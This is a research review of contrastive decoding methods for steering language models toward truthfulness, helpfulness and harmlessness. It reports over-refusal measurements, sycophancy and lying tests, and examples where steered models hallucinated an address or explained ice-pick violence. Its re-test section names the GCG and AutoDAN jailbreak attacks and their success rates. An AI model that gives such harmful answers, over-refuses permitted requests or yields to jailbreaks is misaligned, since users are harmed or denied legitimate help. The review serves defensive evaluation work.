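### Lying, flattery and confidence

A test of sincerity has to separate what a model asserts from what it believes. The MASK benchmark does this by comparing a model's statements under pressure to lie with its answers when it has no reason to lie. A sycophancy test checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and a calibration test checks whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Bi, Lv and Zhang and their colleagues ran none of these tests. Zhong and colleagues used a request for flattery as their negative instruction, but they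 measured safety.

Steering might help when a user pressures a model to lie. If the model knows the truth and lies only because the user demands it, the true answer may still be nearly as likely as the lie, and a negative instruction that makes the lie more likely could lead the method to choose the true answer instead. But if the pressure makes the lie almost certain even under the positive instruction, the plausibility filter would exclude the true answer.

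Opposite system prompts can also steer a model through its activations, the numbers it computes internally before predicting a token. Researchers run the model under an honest prompt and a deceptive one, find the direction in which the activations differ, and push the activations along it as the model writes. In 2026, this reduced lying in models that had instructions or a motive to deceive, a much closer test of sincerity than TruthfulQA. The method needs only one run of the model per token, but it requires access to the activations and a suitable choice of layer. As with other uses of paired prompts, it is unclear what the difference between the prompts contains. Tiwari and colleagues examined the internal features used by a probe, a simple classifier that predicts truth from activations, and found that many had little effect on the model's answers. Removing 16 features that did affect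 the answers changed "true" to "false" 86 times and the reverse only 4 times, without making the model more accurate. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, used a method that included a fitted filter to steer activations for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. Removing the filter and keeping the rest of the intervention did not consistently weaken the effect, so comparing the full method only with an unmodified model would have overstated the filter's contribution. Similarly, comparing instruction contrast with a model that has no positive instruction can overstate what the contrast adds.

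The closest evidence on uncertainty comes from the written answers in Lv and colleagues' study. When asked who won the 2032 US presidential election, LLaMA-7B named Donald Trump under the positive instruction alone and replied "I have no comment" with the contrast. Overall, uninformative replies rose from 3.8% to 6.9% while the number of true, informative answers also rose slightly, which suggests the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. But the positive instruction was to give exactly this reply, and a refusal doesn't show how confident the model is. The steered probabilities don't show this either, because the subtraction can double the odds in favour of an answer without any new evidence that it is true.

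## Does it make a model more helpful, and can several traits be raised together?

Bi and colleagues count a reply as helpful when it follows the text supplied in the prompt, even if that text is false. By this measure, instruction contrast makes models far more helpful than no special instruction does, but only a little more helpful than a good prompt does. Two other groups tested helpfulness in a more ordinary sense, and one also steered several traits at once.

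### Tracing an answer token by token

An accuracy score shows which answer a model gave, but not how close it came to giving another. To measure that closeness, Bi and colleagues took questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark that pairs each question with a false statement, so that the supplied answer differs from the one the model memorised in training. Their program finds the first token in the model's output where the two answers differ, and records the logit and rank of each answer's token at that position.

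In one case, the prompt states that the television producer Marc Cherry is a citizen of Bulgaria. With the positive instruction and this statement, the logit of "Bulgaria" rose from 5.6 to 18.5, moving it from 186th place to first. In the case of Marcellin Champagnat, "English" moved from fourth place to second but remained 0.516 below "French". In another case, "Asia" rose by only 1.8 but still came first because "Europe" fell by 6.3.

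Across the benchmark, the positive instruction mostly raised the supplied answer and left the memorised one stable or slightly lower, while the negative instruction raised the memorised answer and hardly affected the supplied one. The subtraction depends on this difference. At a gamma of 0.5, "English" overtakes "French" if "French" leads by more than 1.03 logits under the negative instruction, a modest lead for an answer that this instruction favours.

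### Against no prompt and against a good one

Bi and colleagues then tested four models on three sets of questions with false passages: an altered version of Natural Questions, ConFiQA and CoConflictQA. They measured how often replies matched the answer in the passage and how often they matched the memorised one. They also tried ordinary decoding with two prompts from earlier work. One ties the question to the passage, and the other presents the passage as somebody's opinion and asks about that opinion.

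These are the results on Natural Questions, in per cent. "Better prompt" means whichever of the two prompts did better on that measure.

| Model | Supplied answer: no prompt | Better prompt | Contrast | Memorised answer: no prompt | Better prompt | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.35 | 74.59 | 75.99 | 43.75 | 15.39 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.92 | 74.39 | 72.69 | 34.05 | 20.99 | 6.59 |
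| Mistral-7B | 46.19 | 73.39 | 86.19 | 58.59 | 16.99 | 3.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.39 | 82.59 | 90.39 | 32.39 | 17.59 | 14.39 |

Bi and colleagues report an average improvement of 62.6% in matching the supplied answer, relative to the model with no prompt. Relative to the better prompt, the improvement is 6.6%. In percentage points, the average gain is 29.6 over no prompt but 5.1 over the better prompt, so a prompt alone could have achieved about five-sixths of the gain. The rest comes almost entirely from Mistral and Qwen.

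The gains on the other two datasets also shrink when measured against the better prompt. The average gain in matching the supplied answer falls from 31.4 points to 1.2 on ConFiQA and from 7.4 to 3.2 on CoConflictQA.

The contrast is more reliable at suppressing the memorised answer. On Natural Questions, it produced memorised answers 3 to 14 percentage points less often than the better prompt, and it produced fewer than either prompt for every model and dataset. But the model doesn't always give the supplied answer instead. With the contrast, Llama-2-7B's percentages for memorised and supplied answers add up to 82, so at least 18% of its replies matched neither.

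The percentages can also add up to more than 100, because a reply can mention both answers. Llama-3-8B's best score for the supplied answer, 74.39%, came from the prompt that refers to the given text. With that prompt, 41.39% of replies matched the memorised answer, so at least 15.78% contained both. The contrast scored slightly lower on the supplied answer, but its replies probably made it much clearer which answer the model was giving.

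Qwen2.5-7B is an exception on ConFiQA. The contrast raised its rate of memorised answers from 15.4% with no prompt to 29.5%, although Bi and colleagues describe the contrast as consistently lowest on this measure. With no prompt, at least 40% of the model's replies matched neither answer, so both rates could rise.

Even the comparison with the better prompt doesn't fully isolate the effect of contrasting positive and negative instructions, because Bi and colleagues don't report results for their own positive instruction with ordinary decoding. That instruction might do better or worse than the two borrowed prompts.

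They also added the contrast to two existing methods for giving a model new facts through its prompt. When there were 1,000 new facts, the contrast improved accuracy in ten of twelve comparisons. The largest gain was for MeLLo, which splits a question into steps and looks up a fact for each. With Llama-2-7B, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 32.6% to 43.1%. IKE, which shows the model examples of how to use new facts, never gained more than 2 points.

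### Removing the passage instead

An earlier method needs no negative instruction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which contrasts the model's prediction with the passage against its prediction without it:

score = (1 + w) × logit with passage − w × logit without passage

This is the guidance form. In the paper's opening example, the passage lists three World Cups that Argentina has won, but the model still answers "Two", as its older training data would support. The prediction made without the passage reflects that outdated answer, so subtracting it gives the passage more weight. (Self-CD was developed by a different group, also led by a researcher named Shi.)

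They set w to 1 for questions where the passage and the model's memory conflict, which is equivalent to a gamma of 0.5. NQ-Swap replaces the true answer in a passage with a random name of the same kind of thing. MemoTrap asks for a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar ending, such as "Better late than" followed by "early". The table shows the share of exactly correct answers under greedy decoding with the passage, and then with the contrast:

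| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | Natural Questions, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6% → 37.7% | 25.8% → 50.6% | 23.8% → 34.0% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | 73.0% → 77.1% | 82.0% → 88.7% | 85.5% → 82.5% |

Both sides of each comparison include the passage, so the contrast accounts for the whole difference. LLaMA-30B, which had no training in following instructions, improved greatly. FLAN-T5 had such training and already used the passage most of the time, and it gained much less on NQ-Swap. It lost three points on the unaltered questions, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its training on that dataset. The pattern resembles Bi and colleagues' results, where the contrast added little to a good prompt.

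A negative instruction and context-aware decoding may subtract nearly the same thing. Bi and colleagues observed that telling a model to use its own knowledge made it behave effectively as if the passage weren't there, and context-aware decoding removes the passage. They cite context-aware decoding, the older method, but don't test it, so it's unclear whether a written negative instruction works any better than deleting the passage.

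### When the passage is wrong

Following the supplied text is a reasonable stand-in for helpfulness when a user wants a summary or provides information newer than the model's training data, but a poor one when the text comes from an unreliable search result.

In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what methods like context-aware decoding do with a false passage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true answer leads a false one by 2 logits without the passage and trails it by 1 with the passage. Ordinary decoding with the passage already gives the false answer, which is 2.7 times as likely as the true one. Context-aware decoding with w at 1 increases the true answer's deficit to 2 × 1 + 2 = 4 logits, making the false answer 55 times as likely. Averaging the two predictions would leave the true answer half a logit ahead.

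Jiang and colleagues asked each model three versions of every question without a passage, to find out which facts it knew, and then supplied true and false passages. When the model knew the answer and the passage was false, existing contrastive methods gave the exact correct answer less than 6% of the time. Their own method raised this to between 16% and 33%. At each token, it compares the model's confidence with and without the passage. It amplifies the passage's influence only when the passage makes the model more confident, and otherwise blends the predictions made with and without it. Confidence is an imperfect guide, and the method still failed on at least two-thirds of these questions.

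They didn't test written pairs of instructions. But Bi and colleagues deliberately made their altered passages false, and with the contrast their four models gave the false answer 73% to 90% of the time on Natural Questions. A high score on that test also shows how easily a bad document can mislead the model.

### Ordinary usefulness

The clearest evidence about everyday requests comes from the safety experiments of Zhong and colleagues. On AlpacaEval's 804 general requests, contrasting the positive and negative instructions raised Vicuna-7B's win rate from 48.2% to 52.8%. Alpaca-7B gained slightly more, at six points. The baseline included the positive instruction, as it did in the safety tests.

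On MMLU, a collection of 14,042 exam-style questions, Alpaca-7B's accuracy rose from 47.7% to 47.9% and Vicuna-7B's from 43.8% to 43.9%. These gains, about 28 and 14 questions, could easily be chance. The contrast seems to have improved how the models replied without measurably changing how much they knew.

The safety pair also contrasts "helpful" with "unhelpful", and subtracting an unhelpful assistant's prediction could by itself improve answers to ordinary requests. The result may therefore not carry over to a pair that mentions only safety. ChatGPT judged the replies, and language-model judges often rate longer answers higher, which might explain some of the gain.

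Fu and colleagues steered base models towards helpfulness alone and scored the replies with a reward model. On HH-RLHF, Phi-2's average score rose from 1.43 to 1.76 and Llama-2-7B's from 0.47 to 1.03. Unlike Zhong and colleagues' comparison, this one includes the effect of the positive instruction. That instruction is to give detailed answers, which the reward model tends to score higher.

### Steering several traits at once

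Bi and colleagues never ran two pairs together, and a combined pair like Zhong and colleagues' can't give one trait more weight than another.

Fu and colleagues wanted users to set that balance because the traits conflict. They had Phi-2 reply to requests from HH-RLHF and from SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models scored each reply for both traits. The rank correlation between the two scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.51 on HH-RLHF and −0.61 on SafeRLHF. More helpful replies tended to be less harmless, as one would expect when many of the requests are dangerous and a detailed answer can do more harm than a vague one.

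The method, MCA, scores each token by a weighted sum of the traits' P+/P- ratios, with weights that add up to 1. Running the model at many weights produces a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, with one trait's average score on each axis. A curve further from the origin is better because it offers more of one trait for the same amount of the other.

Without steering, a model occupies a single point on this graph. MCA turned that point into a curve for both Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, whether the traits were helpfulness and harmlessness or helpfulness and humour. With a few exceptions, the curve was further out when the model had gone through SFT first. In the three-trait test, MCA improved Phi-2's helpfulness, harmlessness and humour at once, both before and after SFT. SFT alone tended to improve one trait at the expense of the other two.

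These results depend on the reward models, which agreed with human preferences in only 73% to 78% of comparisons. The third trait was humour, so the experiment doesn't show that honesty can rise along with the other two.

The formula may explain why MCA did worse in the ablation without negative instructions. Without them, the score is the logarithm of a weighted average of the P+ predictions. Sampling from that average is the same as picking one positive instruction at random for each token, with the weights as probabilities. No token can therefore be more likely than it is under the positive instruction that favors it most, a limit that the contrast with negative instructions removes.

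### Do the weights move the traits smoothly?

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. In an invented example, the user has asked a risky question, and only "Sorry" and "Here" pass the filter. For the harmlessness pair, the ratio is 50 for "Sorry" and 0.5 for "Here". For the helpfulness pair, it is 0.5 for "Sorry" and 3 for "Here". The chance of sampling "Sorry" depends on the weights as follows:

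| Weight on harmlessness | Weight on helpfulness | Chance of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 98% |

Most of the change happens before the harmlessness weight reaches 0.1, because the harmlessness pair produces much larger ratios. Using the same negative instruction for all traits, as Fu and colleagues did on HH-RLHF, reduces this problem, since one trait can no longer dominate merely because its own negative prediction is close to zero.

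Fu and colleagues plotted reward scores at helpfulness weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. As the weight increased, helpfulness scores gradually rose and harmlessness scores fell, for both models and on both datasets. The control therefore works on average, but three settings are too few to tell how evenly the traits change between them.

Individual replies can change abruptly as the weights change. When asked how to hurt someone with an ice pick, Llama-2-7B replied "Hi there." with harmlessness weighted at 0.9, neither answering nor refusing. With equal weights, it mixed warnings with a suggestion to look for tutorials, and with helpfulness at 0.9, it explained how to use the ice pick as a weapon. Across these three settings, the helpfulness score jumped from −2.34 to 1.70 and then rose only slightly to 1.82, while the harmlessness score fell from 1.91 to 0.71 and then to −1.82.

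Another example shows what can happen when nobody steers for honesty. A user asked for a baseball player's home address. As the helpfulness weight rose, Phi-2 after SFT placed the home in Illinois, then gave a street address in Texas, then one in Missouri with details of the neighbourhood. The answers contradict one another, so the model probably invented at least some of them, yet the helpfulness score rose from 1.43 to 2.29 and then to 4.05. The model didn't refuse even with harmlessness at 0.9.

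Other ways of balancing traits also offer adjustable control. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports controlled and predictable movement along trade-off curves when a trained reward model chooses among possible continuations. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains one model to respond to weights written in its prompt, and focuses training on the balances the model currently handles worst. This method produced the best trade-off curve on most tasks. Its largest advantages came at balances that a fixed set of training weights had covered poorly, which shows that control can be uneven in trained models too.

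### The cost of each added trait

Generating each token takes 2n passes through the model if each of n traits has its own pair of instructions, or n + 1 if all the traits share one negative instruction. Three traits therefore need six or four passes, compared with one for ordinary decoding. A single pair that combines all the traits, like Zhong and colleagues', needs only two passes regardless of the number of traits, but the traits can't be weighted separately.

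Decoding time rises slightly less than in proportion to the number of passes. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) puts the computation for context-aware decoding, which uses two passes, at twice that of ordinary decoding. Bi and colleagues measured 1.65 to 1.79 times the usual time per token for their two passes. The time probably less than doubled because a graphics processor can handle some of the work in parallel.

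### Letting a program choose the weights

Users may not know which weights they want. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) proposed RMOD, which sets the weights during decoding to protect whichever trait is doing worst. It uses value functions instead of paired instructions. These are trained to predict, from an unfinished reply, the score each reward model will give the finished one.

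RMOD has the language model write 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each. The value functions predict every trait's score for each continuation. RMOD then searches for the weights that put the most emphasis on the weakest traits, and keeps the continuation with the highest weighted score. It repeats these steps until the reply is complete. One setting controls how far the weights concentrate on the weakest trait. When it is low, RMOD behaves almost as if all the weights were equal.

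Son and colleagues tested a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. In a test with five traits, equal weights improved four of them at the expense of the fifth, safety, while RMOD raised safety and lost little on the other four. On Anthropic's data, they had GPT-4o judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and counted how often a reply's weaker trait beat that of the unsteered model. RMOD won 59.1% of the time and equal weights 57.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. RMOD stayed ahead of equal weights with up to ten traits, but both methods did worse as the number of traits grew.

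The main RMOD experiments don't include MCA, so they don't show which of the two balances traits better. MCA needs no trained value functions, though it uses reward models to write its instructions. RMOD is slow, taking 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens compared with 0.32 for ordinary decoding. The version with equal weights still takes 3.14 seconds, so almost all of that time goes into writing and scoring the 16 continuations. When Son and colleagues fine-tuned the model on RMOD's replies, it ran at normal speed and won 57.9% of the time.

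## Do the gains hold in independent tests?

In an independent test of four models, the gains in truthfulness held up, but those in harmlessness mostly didn't. When users directly asked for something harmful, a safety prompt alone did better on every model than contrasting positive and negative instructions.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tested instruction contrast independently in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. They work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, and had no part in developing the method. They first reviewed 27 papers on changing a model's behaviour without training it. Twenty-two aimed to reduce unsafe replies or block jailbreaks, and few measured side effects. The papers also used different tests, which makes their methods hard to compare. Si and colleagues therefore ran the same tests on eight methods,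 including ROSE, Zhong and colleagues' version of instruction contrast.

### Harmful requests asked directly

They tested the chat versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The most relevant settings here are the plain model, the model with the Llama 2 system prompt, and ROSE. ROSE uses that same prompt as its positive instruction, so the difference between the last two settings is the effect of contrasting it with a negative instruction.

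For harmlessness they used 200 requests from HarmBench, a collection of requests for dangerous or forbidden content. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "unethical". These are the refusal rates:

| Model | Plain | Safety prompt alone | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.5% | 100% | 99.0% |
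| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5% | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0% | 97.5% | 70.0% |

On Llama-2-7B, the prompt alone produced only two more refusals than ROSE. On Mistral-7B, the prompt added 45 refusals and ROSE's contrast removed 15 of them. Both Llama 3.1 models refused less often with ROSE than with no system prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model, the largest in this test, refused 195 of the 200 requests with the prompt alone and 140 with ROSE. That drop was the biggest of any model tested and far too large to be chance, although Zhong and colleagues had expected their method to help extremely large models.

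### Why the Llama 3.1 models refused less

Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe replies are particularly hard to elicit from Llama 3 models. A model with thorough safety training may not follow an instruction to be harmful, which would leave the method with nothing useful to subtract.

This can't be the whole explanation. If the negative instruction had no effect, the two predictions would be the same, and greedy decoding would give the same replies as the safety prompt alone, with the same 97.5% refusal rate. The rate fell, so the subtraction must have penalised refusals.

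That could happen if the model refuses more firmly under the negative instruction than under the positive one. An instruction to ignore morality and obey every command looks a lot like a jailbreak, which safety training teaches models to refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that refusing is 9 times as likely as complying under the positive instruction and 199 times as likely under the negative one. At a gamma of 0.5, the subtraction divides 9 by the square root of 199, or about 14. Complying is then about 1.6 times as likely as refusing, so the model answers a request it would have refused with the positive instruction alone.

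Running the negative instruction alone would test this explanation, but Si and colleagues don't report that setting. Dong and colleagues saw a similar reversal in one model, which refused fewer off-topic questions after they subtracted an overly helpful assistant's prediction. Safety training alone doesn't predict the reversal, because Llama-2-7B also had plenty of it but gave only two fewer refusals. The model may have assigned refusals too high a probability for the subtraction to overturn.

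ROSE has no plausibility filter, so it can overturn even quite confident refusals. A filter might have prevented much of the damage.

The scoring could also be at fault. Its broad list of refusal phrases includes "illegal", "harmful" and "As an", so a reply that gives dangerous instructions and then warns that they are illegal counts as a refusal. A reply that steers the user towards something safe counts as a failure if it uses none of the listed phrases. If the model refuses in stock phrases under the negative instruction, subtracting its predictions under that instruction makes those phrases less likely. ROSE might then refuse in unusual words that the scoring program would miss.

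Researchers have compared phrase matching with human judgements mainly on harmless requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which phrase matching came close to the judgements of three annotators on XSTest and OKTest. The paper uses phrase matching to measure over-refusal, but it uses a safety classifier to measure successful attacks, because judging whether a reply is harmful is different from judging whether it is a refusal.

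Another result from Si and colleagues shows that a low refusal rate can be misleading. One of the other methods lowered Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate to 0%, but the model's replies to ordinary requests also scored 1 out of 10, the lowest possible mark. The model had apparently stopped writing usable text, and the program counted this as a failure to refuse. With ROSE, the same model scored 8.3 on ordinary requests, so broken text probably didn't cause its 70% refusal rate. Someone would have to read the HarmBench replies to find out how many of those not counted as refusals were harmful.

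### Under attack, the contrast can help

Si and colleagues also attacked the three smaller models with two automated methods. GCG searches for a string of characters, often gibberish, that makes a model comply when added to a request. AutoDAN instead evolves readable jailbreak prompts. An attack succeeds here if the reply contains no refusal phrase, so lower rates are better:

| Model | Attack | Plain | Safety prompt alone | ROSE |
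|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 78.0% | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| Mistral-7B | AutoDAN | 76.0% | 61.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 39.5% | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | AutoDAN | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 58.0% | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AutoDAN | 71.0% | 52.5% | 21.5% |

The prompt alone worked better than the contrast against GCG on all three models. The contrast's clearest safety benefit in the re-test was against AutoDAN on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where it cut successful attacks by more than half compared with the prompt alone.

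The negative instruction fails to make the model willing to comply, but AutoDAN's prompts may succeed. The contrast can use the negative prediction only when that prediction gives complying a higher probability than the positive one does. Suppose an attack makes complying twice as likely as refusing under the positive instruction and 50 times as likely under the negative one. Subtracting the negative prediction with a gamma of 0.5 then makes refusing about 3.5 times as likely as complying.

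This helps reconcile the re-test with the results of Bi and colleagues, whose contrast raised Llama-3-8B's rate of safe replies to SafeEdit's attack prompts from 12% to 95%. Those prompts are mostly readable jailbreaks, so AutoDAN is the closer comparison. The contrast may well have contributed to the gain in safe replies.

The results on harmful questions without an attack are harder to reconcile. Bi and colleagues' contrast raised Llama-3-8B from 55% to 93% on these questions, while ROSE made Llama-3.1-8B refuse less. But the two groups used different questions, instructions and scoring, and only Bi and colleagues used a plausibility filter. Their positive instruction alone could also have produced the whole rise. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the better of two safety prompts, used without contrast, raised the newer Qwen3-8B's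 safe replies on HarmBench by a similar amount, from 64.3% to 96.8%.

### Over-refusal

On two of the models, the contrast unexpectedly reduced over-refusal compared with the safety prompt. Mistral-7B refused 9% of XSTest's harmless requests with no prompt, 23% with the safety prompt and 12% with ROSE. On Llama-2-7B, the prompt raised over-refusal from 40% to 91%, and the contrast brought it back to 40%.

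If these models refuse even more under the negative instruction, the subtraction would weaken all refusals and overturn the least certain ones first. Llama-2-7B's results fit this explanation well. With the contrast, it still refused 99% of harmful requests but answered many harmless ones that it had refused with the prompt alone. The effect resembles that of Self-CD, which deliberately subtracts the prediction made under a safety prompt to reduce over-refusal.

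Llama-3.1-8B fits this pattern less well. Its over-refusal rose from 5% to 10% with the prompt and apparently to about 14% with ROSE. The reported rates are all whole percentages, which suggests around 100 harmless requests per model, so the increase from the prompt to ROSE may be only four replies.

### The gain in truthfulness

On TruthfulQA, ROSE beat both the plain model and the prompt alone every time. These are the MC1 scores, which show how often the best answer beats every false one:

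| Model | Plain | Safety prompt alone | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.7% | 50.4% | 56.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.5% | 32.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7% | 36.1% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.1% | 43.3% | 53.1% |

The average gain over the plain model is 9.2 points, of which 6.7 come from subtracting the negative prediction. The two newest models gained the most from this subtraction. On HarmBench, however, all of the improvement came from the safety prompt.

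ROSE's instructions were meant to improve safety, but the negative one describes a dishonest assistant and permits false information, so it isn't surprising that subtracting it affects truthfulness. The test's format may also explain why ROSE succeeded here but failed on HarmBench. In the multiple-choice version, the model doesn't write a reply, so a safety-trained model can't refuse the negative instruction. For ROSE to work, that instruction only has to make false answers slightly more likely.

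To improve truthfulness, Si and colleagues recommend methods that change a model's internal activations, and they describe the gains from changes to decoding as modest. Yet ROSE had the highest MC1 score of all the methods they tested on every model, although on Llama-2-7B it led by only 0.2 points. They didn't test written answers, where Lv and colleagues found a much smaller gain, or whether a model tells the truth under pressure to lie.

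### Bias, knowledge and general quality

Zhong and colleagues reported that ROSE kept or improved a model's general abilities. Their baseline already included the safety prompt, so it couldn't reveal any harm that the prompt itself did. Si and colleagues' results allow for that. Each cell below gives the score for the plain model, then with the prompt alone, then with ROSE:

| Model | BBQ (bias) | MMLU (knowledge) | MT-Bench (quality, 1 to 10) |
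|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 86.7% → 76.8% → 67.7% | 55.6% → 52.1% → 52.4% | 8.18 → 7.84 → 7.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.1% → 42.1% → 42.2% | 23.7% → 22.0% → 22.3% | 6.96 → 5.88 → 6.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.7% → 73.9% → 68.6% | 45.4% → 28.4% → 28.5% | 7.50 → 7.85 → 7.81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.8% → 92.4% → 86.7% | 63.8% → 55.7% → 48.8% | 8.95 → 8.94 → 8.29 |

BBQ describes short scenes involving people from different social groups and asks questions that can lead a model to rely on a stereotype. Accuracy fell on every model. The prompt caused all of the drop on Llama-2-7B and about half of it on Mistral-7B. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the contrast lowered accuracy more than twice as much as the prompt did.

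Si and colleagues suggest that biased replies are hard to elicit with a negative instruction. That could explain why subtracting the prediction made under such an instruction doesn't help, but not why it makes results worse. ROSE's negative instruction covers much more than prejudice, and the contrast amplifies every difference between the two predictions, including those unrelated to bias. Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more prejudiced, because a model loses marks both for choosing the stereotyped answer and for saying that it can't tell when the scene states the answer.

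The prompt accounts for all of Llama-3.1-8B's drop on MMLU from 45.4% to 28.4%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The prompt can't erase what the model knows, so it probably disrupted how the model answers. Llama-2-7B scored below 25% even without a prompt, so its results are uninformative. The contrast itself changed the three smaller models' scores by no more than 0.3 points, much as Zhong and colleagues found. On Llama-3.1-70B, however, it lowered the score by 6.9 points, in addition to the 8.1 lost to the prompt.

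The contrast's effect on reply quality varied by model. Gemma-3-27B, a language model, graded replies to MT-Bench's open-ended questions. Relative to the prompt alone, the contrast lowered the score by about 0.7 on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, left it almost unchanged on Llama-3.1-8B and raised it by 0.8 on Llama-2-7B. The safety prompt had made Llama-2-7B less useful, and the contrast reversed most of that loss, as it did with over-refusal.

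ROSE also made a common type of watermark easier to detect. This watermark makes a secret, changing set of "green" tokens slightly more likely, so that software can later detect the excess. With ROSE, the share of green tokens roughly doubled, for example from 35.5% to 80.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. Si and colleagues count this as an improvement. The flattening effect of the subtraction may be the cause, since the same watermark bonus changes more tokens when the gaps between logits are smaller. If so, the watermark is easier to detect because it changes more of the model's text.

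### Compared with steering activations

Some of the other methods steer a model's activations. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) finds the direction to push in by comparing examples of a wanted behaviour with examples of its opposite. Si and colleagues tested one such direction for refusal and another meant to make the model more truthful. Spectral editing of activations (SEA) instead uses examples to find which patterns in the activations to keep and which to remove. The results below, which include the layer-based contrast DoLa, are for Llama-3.1-8B:

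| Method | HarmBench refusals | AutoDAN success | TruthfulQA MC1 | BBQ | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.5% | 71.0% | 30.7% | 83.7% | 7.50 |
| Safety prompt | 97.5% | 52.5% | 36.1% | 73.9% | 7.85 |
| ROSE | 83.0% | 21.5% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 7.81 |
| CAA, refusal | 85.5% | 77.0% | 29.7% | 79.2% | 6.81 |
| CAA, truthfulness | 99.0% | 18.5% | 33.5% | 80.6% | 4.83 |
| SEA, truthfulness | 90.5% | 68.0% | 30.6% | 83.3% | 7.45 |
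| SEA, bias | 7.0% | 99.0% | 33.0% | 72.6% | 1.01 |
| DoLa, upper layers | 91.0% | 67.5% | 31.0% | 83.7% | 7.90 |

Steering activations wasn't a reliable alternative. Adding the refusal direction made the model refuse slightly less. Adding the truthfulness direction helped safety much more than truthfulness, and badly damaged ordinary replies. SEA's bias version made this model almost useless, although it had raised BBQ accuracy on Mistral-7B. Si and colleagues mostly used settings from earlier work, and note that these often don't transfer between models. Better tuning of ROSE or the other methods might change the ranking.

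Goal prioritisation, a more elaborate prompt, did better on safety. It tells the model to put safety first and shows it two examples, a harmful request being refused and a harmless one being answered. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut AutoDAN's success rate to 3%, compared with 21.5% for ROSE, and scored 8.50 on MT-Bench. But MMLU accuracy fell to 22%, and on Mistral-7B over-refusal rose to 38%.

Si and colleagues also tried eight combinations of methods on Llama-2-7B, and none improved safety, truthfulness and bias all at once. One combination added ROSE and SEA to a prompt that makes the model consider the user's intentions first. It raised MC1 from 31.5% to 41.4% and cut GCG's success rate from 39.5% to 2%, but also doubled over-refusal to 81% and lowered BBQ accuracy by 10 points.

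### A warning from image models

Researchers have examined contrastive decoding more critically in models that answer questions about images. These models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, and several methods try to prevent this by subtracting the prediction the model makes when its input is distorted.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined results on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions. On one set of photographs, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" 39.2% of the time. Contrasting its outputs with those for a noisy image raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already said "yes" too often, the same method raised the rate from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

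The noisy image was supposed to make the model report objects that weren't there. Instead, it made the model answer "no" more often, so subtracting its prediction pushed every answer towards "yes". Adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible gave similar gains. ROSE may have had the same kind of problem on Llama 3.1, with a negative input that didn't produce the intended errors.

The plausibility filter also made the contrast look more effective than it was. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling would choose "yes" about one time in eleven, but the filter removes that option, so the model always answers "no". When the baseline sampled without a filter, adding the filter alone produced nearly all of the improvement credited to the contrast.

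Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended this criticism to written captions. One of their three methods subtracts the prediction under a misleading instruction, so it closely resembles instruction contrast. On yes-or-no questions, they measured how far this method pushed the model away from each "yes". It pushed harder against a wrong "yes" than a correct one 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But whether the answer was wrong explained less than 3% of the variation in the push.

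Across the three methods, the contrast raised the scores of objects that weren't in the image about as often as it lowered them. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size and kept the filter, the captions scored as well or better. Most of the original improvement came from the filter making sampling behave like greedy decoding.

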